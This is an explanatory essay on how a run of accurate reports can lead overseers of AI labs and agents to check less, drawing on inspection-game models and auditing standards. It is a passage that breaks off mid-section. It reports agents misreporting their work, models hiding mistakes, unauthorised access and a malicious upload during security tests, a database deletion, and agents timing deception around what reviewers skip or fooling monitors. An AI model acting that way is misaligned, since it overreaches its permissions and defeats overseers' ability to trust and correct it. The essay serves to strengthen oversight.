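# How Good Reporting Can Weaken the Oversight of AI Labs and AI Systems

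## What does it mean for good reporting to weaken oversight?

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking the conduct of the companies, or labs, that build AI systems, and of the systems themselves once they are in use. The *overseer* may be a government agency, an outside auditor, an employee who reviews an AI system's work, or another AI system. Few overseers watch the work as it happens. Most depend on *reports*, which are the overseen party's accounts of its own conduct, such as a lab's safety report or the summary an AI agent writes when it finishes a task. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by editing files or sending messages, with little human direction.) An overseer can accept a report as it stands or *verify* it, which means checking it against evidence that the reporter did not write or select.

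An overseer who has checked many reports and found them accurate has a reason to check fewer of the next ones. Checking less frees effort for other work if the reporter deserves that trust, but failures go unseen if the reporter doesn't deserve it or stops deserving it.

Suppose an agent repairs faults in a company's billing software. After each repair, it sends a reviewer a short report on what was wrong, what it changed and which tests it ran. At first the reviewer opens the changed files and reruns the tests, and everything matches the report. By the tenth report the reviewer only glances at the list of files, and by the twentieth only reads the summary before approving. The twenty-first report looks like the others. In it the agent says that all the tests passed, but it ran only some of them. The reviewer approves it, and customers receive wrong bills until one of them complains.

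Something close to this happened in 2026 at SaaStr, which runs events and a website for software businesses. At first, its staff read every chat and email that a new agent produced. The agent worked well, so they stopped checking its output and moved on to deploying other agents, of which they had almost thirty. A bug in the vendor's platform then cut off most of the agent's supply of new data. No alarm went off, and the agent's answers became outdated but stayed plausible. Months passed before someone logged in, found the results slightly off and traced the cause. The agent had filed no false report in the strict sense, but its normal-looking output and the absence of any error message had the same effect.

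### From accurate reports to a missed failure

The billing example has six steps, and harm follows only if something further is true at almost every one of them.

1. **The overseer reads the reports.** The reports must be the overseer's main view of the work. This is common with coding agents: Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that developers rarely follow each action, so the agent's report often becomes the primary account of what it did. An overseer with a second view, such as customer complaints, may learn of a failure without opening a report at all.
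2. **The overseer verifies some of them.** These checks must be real enough to produce trust, yet leave out the kind of failure that comes later. A reviewer who has checked only simple repairs knows little about difficult ones.
3. **The reports hold up.** Nothing has to go wrong here. A reliable reporter can produce twenty accurate reports in a row, and so can a reporter with a rare fault or one that is waiting for a better moment to deceive.
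4. **Trust rises.** The overseer now has *earned trust*, an expectation of good conduct that rests on the reporter's past record with this overseer. It becomes dangerous when the overseer extends it to a case that the record does not cover.
5. **Verification falls.** It must fall further than the reporter's reliability warrants, and no other safeguard, such as an automatic test or a second reviewer, may take its place.
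6. **An error or a deception passes.** The faulty report must be one that nobody checks, although a check would have exposed the fault, and the damage must come before anyone finds out by another route.

If one of these conditions fails, the overseer may lose little by checking less. The sixth is harder to meet than it looks, because some checks would not have exposed the fault. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to repair a database with missing tables. It added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. A reviewer who opened the files would have found the code the agent had described. But the code discarded every instruction it received, because each one began with a comment, and the user discovered the problem only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Verifying the repair required testing the result. Confirming that the edit existed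 would have added to the agent's good record without testing its claim that the tables would now exist.

This can happen even when the reporter is honest. The SaaStr failure came from a software bug that the vendor did not know about. Deception does change the odds at the last step, though, because a deceiver can choose which reports to falsify, while honest errors fall on checked and unchecked reports more or less at random. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent able to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly. A long run of accurate reports from such an agent is much less reassuring, particularly if the agent could expect those reports to be checked.

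The aim is *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches how reliable the reporter is in the case at hand. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, says that the strength of a human check depends entirely on this match. A reviewer who trusts too little wastes time on sound work, while one who trusts too much stops checking the work but keeps the role.

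### What makes a report credible

Readers believe reports for various reasons, some much better than others. The reporter may have a record of accuracy, be candid about its own faults, or simply write well.

A record of accuracy is the best evidence of the three, but only verification can create one. Twenty unchecked reports that drew no complaints are not a record of accuracy. SaaStr's staff admit they assumed that no news was good news, and from then on, months of smooth running added nothing to their record of the agent. A record also covers only a particular system in a particular setting, and an accurate one can mislead an overseer who applies it elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading labs, calls one version of this problem "configuration drift": a lab can keep the same model but change its behaviour by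 giving it a new tool or loosening a filter, so that an accurate finding becomes misleading within weeks. The paper also describes audits that examine a lab's most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

Candour about faults is also some evidence of reliability, because admitting a fault usually goes against the reporter's interests. Labs have begun to publish such admissions. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes or making up data, and had set out how it would report such incidents in future. But an overseer cannot tell from admissions alone how much the reporter left out, whether on purpose or not.

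In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real external systems during security tests. It explained that Claude appeared to have mistaken the targets for part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, conceding that it had made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements about them. Closer analysis pointed instead to biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. Staff found the transcripts while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that was to investigate. The July disclosure was candid by ordinary standards, but it was incomplete and partly wrong. An overseer can test candour only by finding faults independently and then checking whether the reporter had mentioned them.

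That leaves polish, meaning fluency, clear organization and a confident tone. In a person's report, polish may be weak evidence of good work, since careless workers often write careless reports. It is much weaker evidence in a language model's report, because the model writes fluently whether or not its work succeeded, but it still influences readers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) identifies convincing false answers as the problem, since obvious mistakes are easy to catch. Research cited in *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, similarly finds that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it is correct. AI verifiers can have the same weakness. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two AI verifiers accepted all 24 of the correctly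 formatted files in which the researchers had planted a defect.

A polished report can weaken oversight even without a long record of reliability behind it. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the developer alexeyondata, describes asking an agent to remove some duplicate cloud resources. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, which "sounded correct" to the developer. It then proposed a single command that would delete everything on a stored list of resources, saying this would be cleaner and simpler. That sounded logical too. But the agent had loaded an older list, which covered the live systems of an online course platform, and the command deleted the platform's database with two and a half years of students' work. The hosting company recovered it a day later. Each of the agent's explanations made sense on its own, and the developer did not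 check which list the command would use.

A well-organized report helps oversight when it leads the reader to the evidence. *Waypoint* notes that sources, unlike explanations, can improve the match between trust and reliability. But a tidy report weakens oversight when it replaces the evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training may push agents toward writing such reports. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve what is easy to skim, so a system trained on those approvals may learn to write smoother summaries without doing better work.

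### Why overseers check less

One Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". That remark is consistent with at least four explanations, which call for different remedies.

The overseer may have made a *justified update*. The reports have held up when checked, the chance of an error now looks small, and another check would probably take more effort than it saves. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models the time that AI saves, a worker stops checking only after checks show that the error rate has fallen below a threshold.

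*Habituation* is a gradual, unintended loss of attention to repeated requests or warnings that are nearly always harmless. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" in people who must click through an agent's constant requests for permission and stop paying close attention to what they approve. A related problem, *automation complacency*, is monitoring an automated system too little because it has been reliable. Both reduce *vigilance*, which includes the effort an overseer puts into verification and the readiness to notice that something is wrong. That readiness can fade while the effort appears unchanged, as when a reviewer still opens every file but takes in nothing.

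A lack of time can weaken oversight even if nobody's beliefs change. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* gives the example of an AI system that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends eleven hours verifying. A firm in that position faces commercial pressure to talk about the three minutes rather than the eleven hours. The model in *Counting the Bandages* raises a similar worry because workers who trust too much finish sooner, and a manager who measures only time will mistake their neglect for productivity.

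Finally, an overseer may be reluctant to spoil a good relationship. Asking a cooperative lab for raw records can seem like an accusation, and the lab may be less forthcoming next time. Financial auditors have a duty of *professional scepticism*, which requires them to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically, regardless of their past dealings with a company. Brundage and colleagues do not measure such reluctance among AI auditors, but they do expect pressure on auditors' independence. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and depend less on payment from the companies they audit.

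A fall in checking looks much the same from outside whatever the reason for it. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether review time drops while approval rates stay constant, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. The first two measures cannot identify the reason on their own, because a reviewer who rightly trusts an improving agent will also read faster and object less. The organisation can get the missing evidence from a *seeded test*, in which it places a known fault among real cases and measures whether reviewers catch it. The table shows what to expect for each reason.

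| Reason for checking less | Where and when checking changes | What happens to a seeded fault |
|---|---|---|
| Justified update | Falls for work with a verified record; rises again after an error, a new model version or an increase in stakes | Reviewers catch it in the cases they still check |
| Habituation | Attention falls across the board, whatever the stakes; recovers after a break or a change of task | Reviewers miss it even with the evidence open in front of them |
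| Lack of time | Falls when workload grows; rises when checks become quicker or the reviewer gets more hours | Reviewers catch it if they open the evidence, but often they do not |
| Reluctance to spoil the relationship | Differs between reporters with equal records, according to how close the overseer is to each; rises when a newcomer takes over | Reviewers notice it but raise it late, gently or not at all |

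These are expectations, not findings, although some evidence bears on the row about time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. Somebody who responds this way had probably been saving effort rather than losing the ability to notice faults. The measures also have drawbacks. Tracking how long employees spend on each review is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers who know the target can learn to meet it without reading any better.

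In practice, people often have more than one reason for checking less. SaaStr's staff had seen the agent perform well, which justified checking it somewhat less. They were also short of time, but they had not grown careless in general, since they still checked the agents that brought in revenue every day. Given the low stakes, it was defensible to check this agent less but not to stop entirely, because that left them with no way to learn that their reason for trusting it no longer held.

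### Who the overseers are and what they see

How easily this happens depends on what the overseer normally sees. Outside bodies that watch labs, such as regulators, auditors and research organisations, usually see the least. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they considered the best of current practice, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing a particular system themselves, but they rely on the company's written statements and interviews with key staff for much of what happens inside the company. At the next level, they also read internal records and repeat a sample of the lab's own tests. Audits at either level can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch intentional deception. The two highest levels, meant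 to address deception, were not yet feasible. Investigators may get more access after an incident. For example, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information.

Staff who review agents often have the opposite problem, which is too much information. They can usually open the changed files and a trace, which is a log of the agent's steps and sometimes its reasoning. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but impactful errors in a long display of an agent's steps. A summary is easier to review, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) identifies two risks in relying on one. A concise result can hide the point at which the agent took the decisive action. The system that acted may also have written the explanation, validation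 and statement of confidence that justify the action, in which case a reviewer who checks the summary against the validation is comparing two reports by the same author.

An *AI monitor* is a model that reads another AI system's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and flags or blocks what looks wrong. It can read every step of every task, which no human reviewer could do, but some of what it reads may be the system's own account of what it is doing. When Anthropic tested its monitors on incidents from its security tests, its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set of monitors, which read the models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. They would have missed it because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the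 monitor accepted that reasoning.

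## When is it reasonable to check a truthful reporter less?

Checks give an overseer evidence about how reliable a reporter is, and the prospect of being checked discourages cheating. A good record reduces the need for evidence but does not by itself reduce the need for deterrence, so how far an overseer can cut back on checks depends on which purpose they serve. Economists have modelled both purposes, mostly for tax collection, factory inspection and arms control.

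### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose an overseer does not know whether a reporter is good or bad. A good reporter is always accurate and a bad one sometimes is not. Let p be the overseer's initial estimate of the chance that the reporter is bad, and let x be the chance that a single check exposes a bad reporter. A bad reporter survives one check with probability 1 − x and n independent checks with probability (1 − x)^n, while a good reporter survives them all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a reporter with n clean checks is nevertheless bad:

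p(1 − x)^n / (p(1 − x)^n + 1 − p)

If p and x are both 0.1, a bad reporter has about a 12% chance of passing 20 checks. The formula then gives 0.012 / 0.912, or about 1.3%, so the overseer's estimate of the chance that the reporter is bad falls from one in ten to about one in 75.

Whether this justifies fewer checks depends on how much effort a check takes and how much it might save. Suppose that exposing a bad reporter saves 500 times the effort of a check, and that the first check has a 1% chance of exposing one. On average, that check saves five times the effort it takes. Every clean result lowers the expected saving, and after 17 of them the next check takes more effort than it can be expected to save. An overseer who still checks everything is wasting effort that could go to a less familiar reporter. But if the same reporter moves on to work in which exposure would save ten times as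 much, the next check is worth making even after 20 clean ones.

The result is also sensitive to x, which combines how often a bad reporter goes wrong with how often a check would detect it. If x is 0.02 instead of 0.1, 20 clean checks reduce the suspicion only from 10% to 6.9%. Overseers rarely know x, although seeded tests can help them estimate it.

### When a clean record is worth nothing

In the formula, n counts checks, not reports, so an unchecked report adds no information if a bad reporter would have filed the same one. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) includes this in a model of repeated inspection, where the inspector learns whether a violation took place only in the periods with an inspection. Unchecked reports carry some information if failures tend to surface another way, such as through customer complaints. The absence of any such sign of failure then works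 like a weak check, with its own small x.

A reporter who behaves well until the stakes rise is a harder problem, because even real checks before that point are uninformative. There is nothing to find yet, so x is zero and the level of suspicion does not change.

| What lies behind 20 clean reports | Chance that the reporter is bad |
|---|---|
| The overseer checked all 20, with x = 0.1 | 1.3% |
| The overseer checked five, with x = 0.1 | 6.2% |
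| The overseer checked none | 10% |
| The overseer checked all 20, but a bad reporter would have waited for higher stakes | 10% |

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, explains why a reporter with bad motives might be truthful at first. In Sobel's models, one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and only actions can show reliability. Someone becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. They therefore benefit from building a reputation and, in some situations, from exploiting it later. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, conclude that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), trust-building typically comes before exploitation in models of this kind.

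Suppose, as a simplification, that being trusted is worth 1 to a deceiver in each period, and that the relationship has a 90% chance of continuing after each one. The expected value of future trust is then 9, so the deceiver does better to stay honest until a lie would gain more than 9. If the chance of continuing drops to 50%, future trust is worth only 1, and a much smaller gain is enough to make lying worthwhile. An honest reporter and a deceiver could therefore both build a long honest record while temptations are small.

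Salonen and Wiberg analyze a version with five periods, adapted from earlier work by Kreps and Wilson. In each period, a board appoints one of two candidates. The safe candidate always brings the board a benefit of 0.5. The more capable candidate brings 1 by acting well and nothing by acting badly, and the board sees a one-in-three chance that this candidate prefers to act well. For a single period, the board should choose the safe candidate. Over five periods, it can reasonably start with the more capable one, because even a candidate who prefers to act badly will act well for the first three periods to keep the job. That candidate has a one-in-two chance of acting well in the fourth period and will act badly in the fifth. The board's estimate of the chance that the candidate prefers to act well stays at one in three through the first three periods and rises only to one in two if the candidate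 acts well in the fourth.

The board benefits from this arrangement because, as Salonen and Wiberg point out, a bad candidate who behaves well is worth more to it than the safe one. This is a fair defence of relying on reputation, since self-interest can produce good conduct for a long time. But their game gives every period equal weight. If the last period mattered far more than the others, three periods of good service might not make up for bad conduct in it.

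An overseer can make early conduct more informative by raising the stakes in steps. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study a decision-maker with hidden motives who relies on an adviser's reports. Here the reporter is the one with hidden motives, but the reasoning about stakes should carry over. When the potential conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement starts with small stakes and raises them just fast enough to leave a biased party indifferent between cheating now and waiting. A biased party therefore sometimes cheats early, which makes each honest act evidence of good motives. However, a larger conflict calls for smaller stakes at first and faster growth later, which leaves most of the risk near the end.

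### How much checking deterrence requires

A simple inspection game shows how much checking it takes to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a violator gains g if nobody inspects and loses F if somebody does. If the overseer inspects a random share q of the reports, a violation brings the reporter (1 − q)g − qF on average. This is zero when

q = g / (g + F)

A reporter benefits from a violation only if the overseer inspects less often than that rate. With a gain of g = 1 and a penalty of F = 9, the overseer must inspect 10% of reports. If the gain rises to 9 and the penalty stays the same, the rate rises to 50%. The formula doesn't include the reporter's record, because 20 clean checks change neither the gain from a violation nor the penalty for getting caught.

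This gives a minimum rate of inspection, even for a reporter with a perfect record. The amount of checking worth doing for evidence can fall towards zero, but deterrence always requires enough checking to keep violations unprofitable. An overseer who wants both needs the larger of the two amounts.

The minimum is hard to maintain. The other party can gain by breaking the rules if the inspector never inspects, but if the inspector always inspects, nobody breaks them and the inspections look unnecessary. When neither side can commit itself in advance, von Stengel finds that both act at random: the inspector sometimes inspects and the other party sometimes violates. An inspector who can commit to a random schedule does better, because the other party then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. But this inspector keeps finding nothing and may conclude that the schedule is unnecessary.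 A run of clean checks at a 10% rate shows how the reporter behaves at that rate, but is no evidence of what the reporter would do at 1%.

*Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) disputes that an enforcer generally gains by committing first. Depending on how strongly each side responds to the other, an enforcer may do better to wait and match enforcement to the actual level of violation. An overseer who works mainly from reports can seldom do this, because the reports may hide that level.

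Penalties matter as much as stakes. Von Stengel assumes a penalty proportional to the gain, so the simple formula gives the same rate for large and small violations. If the penalty is always nine times the gain, a 10% rate is always enough. But real penalties often have a ceiling. In *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA and the NLRA*, Stansbury (2021) found that under American labour law, even the most egregious first-time violators, who face the heaviest first-offence penalties, would have to expect at least a one-in-three chance of detection for compliance to be more profitable. For typical repeat violators, the required chance was over 78%. Yet some firms in high-risk sectors had only about a 2% chance of a federal inspection in a given year. At a 2% rate, the formula above requires a loss 49 times the gain to deter a violation.

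Higher penalties may not make up for rare inspections in practice. *Regulation enforcement*, a study of American mines from 2004 to 2009, found no improvement in safety when penalties rose and inspection rates stayed the same, but accidents fell significantly when inspections also increased.

The required rate above assumes that an inspection always catches a violation. If it does so only with probability d, the overseer must divide that rate by d. With g = 1 and F = 9, a check that catches half of all violations has to cover 20% of reports, and a check that catches one in ten has to cover all of them. If a check catches fewer than one in ten, even checking every report is not enough, and the overseer needs better checks or a larger penalty. Opening a file to confirm that an edit exists, as in the database case described earlier, may have almost no chance of catching the fault that matters.

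A good record can still affect the minimum indirectly. A trusted reporter has more to lose from exposure, so trust may increase F. This works only if the overseer would withdraw trust after a violation and the reporter cares about losing it.

### Where the models fit AI agents badly

The inspection game fits an AI lab reasonably well, because a company can weigh fines and lost contracts against the gain from hiding something, but it fits AI agents less well.

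Many of an agent's failures are honest errors, which the game does not count as violations. The software bug at SaaStr would have occurred at any inspection rate and under any penalty. Because honest errors cannot be deterred, the overseer should set the inspection rate by the likely number of errors, the damage they do and the chance of catching them.

It is also unclear what an agent loses when caught. Developers can retrain it or remove its permissions, but the agent may not value avoiding either, and a deployed model with fixed weights does not learn from a penalty. The threshold has a clearer meaning during training. If an undetected violation earns a reward of g and a detected one receives a penalty of F, then inspecting less often than the threshold gives violations a positive average reward, so training may strengthen the behaviour the inspections were meant to remove.

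Random inspection also deters false reports only if the reporter cannot tell which reports the overseer will check. Mitchell and colleagues fear that an agent could predict what a reviewer will skip. Such an agent could falsify only those reports, and almost none of its false reports would be checked, whatever the average inspection rate.

Finally, concern for reputation keeps a reporter honest only if the reporter has a stake in the future. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, cooperation succeeds only if firms care enough about later encounters with the regulator to give up short-term gains from evasion. An AI agent may lack such a stake, because it may have no memory of its last task and its developer may replace the model next month. But thousands of copies of one model can work at once, and a check on any copy is evidence about the others if their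 tools and instructions match. Overseers can therefore build a record much faster than they could for one employee, though a fault in the model will also appear in many places at once.

### Lighter inspection as a reward

Winston Harrington's 1988 paper on enforcement leverage showed that there is some room to reward good conduct despite the minimum rate. Harrington wanted to explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model and tests it.

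The regulator divides firms into two groups. It inspects the lenient group rarely and fines violators lightly, and it inspects the strict group often and fines violators heavily. It moves a firm from the lenient group to the strict one if it catches the firm violating, and gives the firm a chance to move back if it later finds the firm complying.

In one of Cason and Gangadharan's examples, compliance costs a firm 200 per period. Firms in the lenient group face a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the strict group face a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The expected fine in the strict group is 150, so a firm that thought only about the present would violate. But a firm that complies there has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group each time it is inspected. That prospect adds an incentive, which economists call *leverage*, that makes compliance worthwhile.

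This arrangement gets more compliance from fewer inspections. In this example, a firm that follows its best policy spends about 31% of its time in the strict group and complies throughout that time, while the regulator inspects it in about 29% of all periods. If the regulator instead kept every such firm in the strict group permanently, it would inspect in half of all periods and get no compliance at all, because firms would gain nothing by complying.

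But a firm with moderate compliance costs complies only in the strict group. Once it returns to the lenient group, its best policy is to cheat until the regulator catches it. The regulator therefore inspects cheating firms less than complying ones. Firms with very low costs comply in both groups, so inspecting them less saves effort and does no harm, while firms with very high costs never comply. A regulator that cannot see costs does not know which kind of firm it is rewarding with lighter inspection. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumption that firms are identical and have known costs, and may not hold when firms have private information.

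Cason and Gangadharan put 114 students through games of this kind. With the numbers above, theory predicts no compliance in the lenient group and full compliance in the strict one. The students complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% in the strict one. The strict group complied more, as predicted, but the gap was smaller than the theory predicts, so an overseer should not rely on finely balanced incentives.

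*Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation for the puzzle that Harrington started from. In its model, the regulator tolerates violations in some contexts to obtain more compliance in others. A firm could then receive leniency as part of a bargain, even if it had not earned it by good conduct in the same area.

The safer way to reward a good record is to reduce inspection only to the minimum needed for deterrence. This need not take many resources, because regulators seldom have to carry out a threat of sanctions against firms that rarely violate (Shimshack and Ward, 2018). When Shimshack and Ward studied American water pollution law, they found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when directed at infrequent violators as at frequent ones. Their result concerns sanctions, not inspections, but it counts against dropping the threat because of a good record.

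A firm's report of its own violation can justify checking that firm less. *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing* (Friesen, 2000) models a US Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for firms that audit themselves and then report and correct what they find. In the model, the agency does not need to inspect a firm that has reported a violation, so it concentrates on firms that report nothing. If it never inspected the firms that report nothing, no firm would audit itself.

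In the simplest case, Friesen's minimum rate reduces to the formula above, where g is the cost of correcting a violation and F is the maximum fine. A correction cost of 1 and a fine of 9 again give 10%. The rate rises if inspections miss violations, auditing is expensive, or violations are rare. Suppose inspections miss half of all violations, a firm has a violation one time in ten, and a self-audit costs a tenth as much as a correction. The minimum is then 40%. Rare violations raise the minimum because the firm pays for every audit but seldom finds anything, so a generally compliant firm needs a stronger reason to keep looking. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find a similar pattern using a different argument. In their best arrangement, inspections continue while the firm reports compliance and stop while it admits non-compliance.

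### Random or scheduled checks

An overseer must decide when to check as well as how much. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) analyses a firm whose quality is either high or low and changes over time. The firm's effort makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Its profits depend on its reputation, which is the public's estimate of its current quality. A regulator wants the firm to make full effort at all times and can pay for an inspection that reveals the firm's true quality to everyone.

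If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment. A firm that knows the date can work hard just before it and relax just afterwards, which the paper calls "window dressing". If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals. A second inspection soon after the first would reveal little, so it is better to wait until uncertainty has built up again.

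Uncertainty builds up because quality changes, which the Bayesian calculation at the start of this section left out. Suppose a firm making full effort has high quality 90% of the time. An inspection that finds high quality raises the regulator's estimate to 100%, but the estimate then falls back towards 90% as the result ages. Past checks on an AI system similarly become less informative as its configuration drifts.

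When the regulator wants both effort and information, the best policy combines the two methods. A firm that has just been inspected gets a fixed "holiday" from inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and moves the rest into a pool for random inspection. It can therefore be optimal to check a firm less for a limited time because it was recently inspected. A long time without an inspection does not make a firm in the pool less likely to face one.

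Other models differ on when inspections should be random or predictable. Ball (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, finds that random inspections are best where work mainly delays breakdowns, and periodic ones are best where it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. Much safety work mainly delays breakdowns, which favours random checks. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, by contrast, predictable inspections produce the highest compliance when the firm also reports its own lapses.

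Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator commits to the whole schedule at the outset and that every inspection reveals the truth. A reviewer who is free to skip the next check because the last several found nothing has not made that commitment. A reporter who knows this can expect the break from inspections to last well beyond its planned end.

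## Do auditors and audit committees ask less of managers they trust?

In the inspection models, the overseer calculates how much checking a track record justifies. Financial auditors, however, go back to the same company year after year, and their profession has long worried that a good relationship with the company's managers makes auditors less demanding.

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, an outside firm of auditors checks them, and the *audit committee*, a small group of board members, oversees both. Committee members do not keep the books or examine invoices, so they depend on what managers tell them and on what the auditor tells them about the managers. These two sources are not fully independent. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes interviews with 21 partners at America's four largest audit firms, who had almost 27 years of experience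 on average. The partners thought committees had become more diligent and independent. But the partners typically resolved contentious accounting questions with management before the committee heard about them, so a committee that hears of no disputes has little evidence that there were none. The partners also thought chief executives and finance chiefs often had the most real influence over hiring and firing the auditor, although American law gives that power to the committee.

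### Why the standards tell auditors to set past honesty aside

The rules on trust apply mainly to auditors, who do most of the verification. SAS 99, an American auditing standard from 2002, required auditors to keep in mind that there might be fraud "regardless of any past experience with the entity" and regardless of whether they thought its managers were honest. Auditors could not accept weak evidence just because they thought the managers were honest. The PCAOB, which regulates audits of American public companies, used this wording until it amended the paragraph in 2010. The current version, PCAOB's *AS 2401*, keeps the rule about past experience and adds that auditors should not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest.

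By Bayes' rule, a clean record should lower suspicion, so this instruction seems to discard evidence. But *AS 2401* also gives reasons to think that clean audits are weak evidence about fraud. Procedures that find errors may not find fraud, because people who commit fraud hide it by withholding or falsifying documents, or by agreeing on a false story with colleagues and outsiders. Auditors have no special training in authenticating documents. Managers can also override controls that otherwise work well. In the earlier formula, an auditor with many clean years may have a large n but a very small x for fraud.

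The standard also warns that otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure. If so, managers' ten honest years at a profitable company are a poor guide to what they will do when the company is about to break the terms of a loan, even if they had no plan to deceive anyone during those years.

A manager's record can still count when auditors assess a new estimate. *AS 2401* suggests that auditors look back at management's earlier estimates and assumptions, which they can compare with what later happened. An auditor might find, for example, that a finance chief has underestimated unpaid bills four years in a row. The auditor can use that as evidence about the fifth estimate without judging the finance chief's character.

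International standards have relied less on auditors' ability to set experience aside. *Professional Skepticism in the 2014 IAASB Handbook*, from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, reproduces the statement that auditors "cannot be expected to disregard past experience" of managers' honesty, but they still had to remain sceptical and obtain persuasive evidence.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes these standards, has since removed a reference to auditors' past experience of managers' honesty from its fraud standard. The old standard told auditors to stay sceptical despite that experience. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains that the board made the change because merely mentioning such experience might undermine scepticism. The board wants auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair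 of eyes". The revised standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on whether it works.

Auditors will still remember ten good years with a company's managers after the phrase is deleted. Another change in the same standard may matter more because it concerns what auditors do. They must design their fraud procedures so that they don't favour evidence that supports management. The board also removed the fraud standard's sentence letting auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise, although the general principle remains in another standard.

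### Trusting people and trusted managers

Experiments can test whether trust weakens oversight in practice. *The effects of trust and management incentives on audit committee judgments* (Rose, Rose and Dibben, 2010) examined how *dispositional trust*, a person's general tendency to trust others, affected audit committee members' judgments when managers had an incentive to *manage earnings*. Managing earnings means using the leeway in accounting to report the profit they want.

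When managers had that incentive, the more trusting members were less likely to support the external auditor. They were also less likely to doubt management's credibility or to think that management was being deceptive. Rose and colleagues found that suspicion explained the difference in support. Less trusting members took the incentive as a sign of possible deception, and this concern led them to back the auditor.

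The experiment does not show which group judged better. A manager with an incentive to mislead may still be honest, and a member who always backs the auditor will sometimes do so when the auditor is wrong. Researchers can also vary the incentives in a case but cannot assign how trusting a member is, so the trusting members may have differed from the others in other ways, such as their experience.

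The greater difficulty is that a trusting disposition differs from trust earned through a good record. A trusting committee member would give the benefit of the doubt even to a new finance chief. The experiment is evidence that trust can weaken an overseer's response to a warning sign, but it does not show that accurate reporting creates trust with the same effect. A board could counter trusting dispositions by appointing more suspicious members, but that would achieve little if a run of accurate reports eventually won them over too.

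Long experience might also make auditors more trusting in general. Rose, Rose and Dibben measured dispositional trust in 216 auditors at the largest firms and found that managers and partners were more trusting than junior staff (*The implications of auditors' dispositional trust and career advancement opportunities*). One explanation is that auditors learn to trust because they seldom meet fraud. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Can you doubt and distrust and still do your job?*, the accounting researcher Noel Harding and colleagues point out that most managers do not try to deceive their auditors, which reinforces a general inclination to trust.

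But the same article mentions research in which less trusting people were less likely to continue a career in auditing. Their departure would make senior auditors more trusting on average even if no individual auditor became more trusting. Researchers would have to follow the same auditors for years to tell these explanations apart.

### What a good earlier audit does to an auditor's judgment

The closest test of earned trust is an experiment that Kerler and Killough published in 2009. They gave a case to 89 professional auditors with experience assessing fraud risk. The case described an earlier audit of the same client, in which working with the managers had been either satisfying or unsatisfying. The auditors reported how much they trusted the managers and assessed the risk of fraud.

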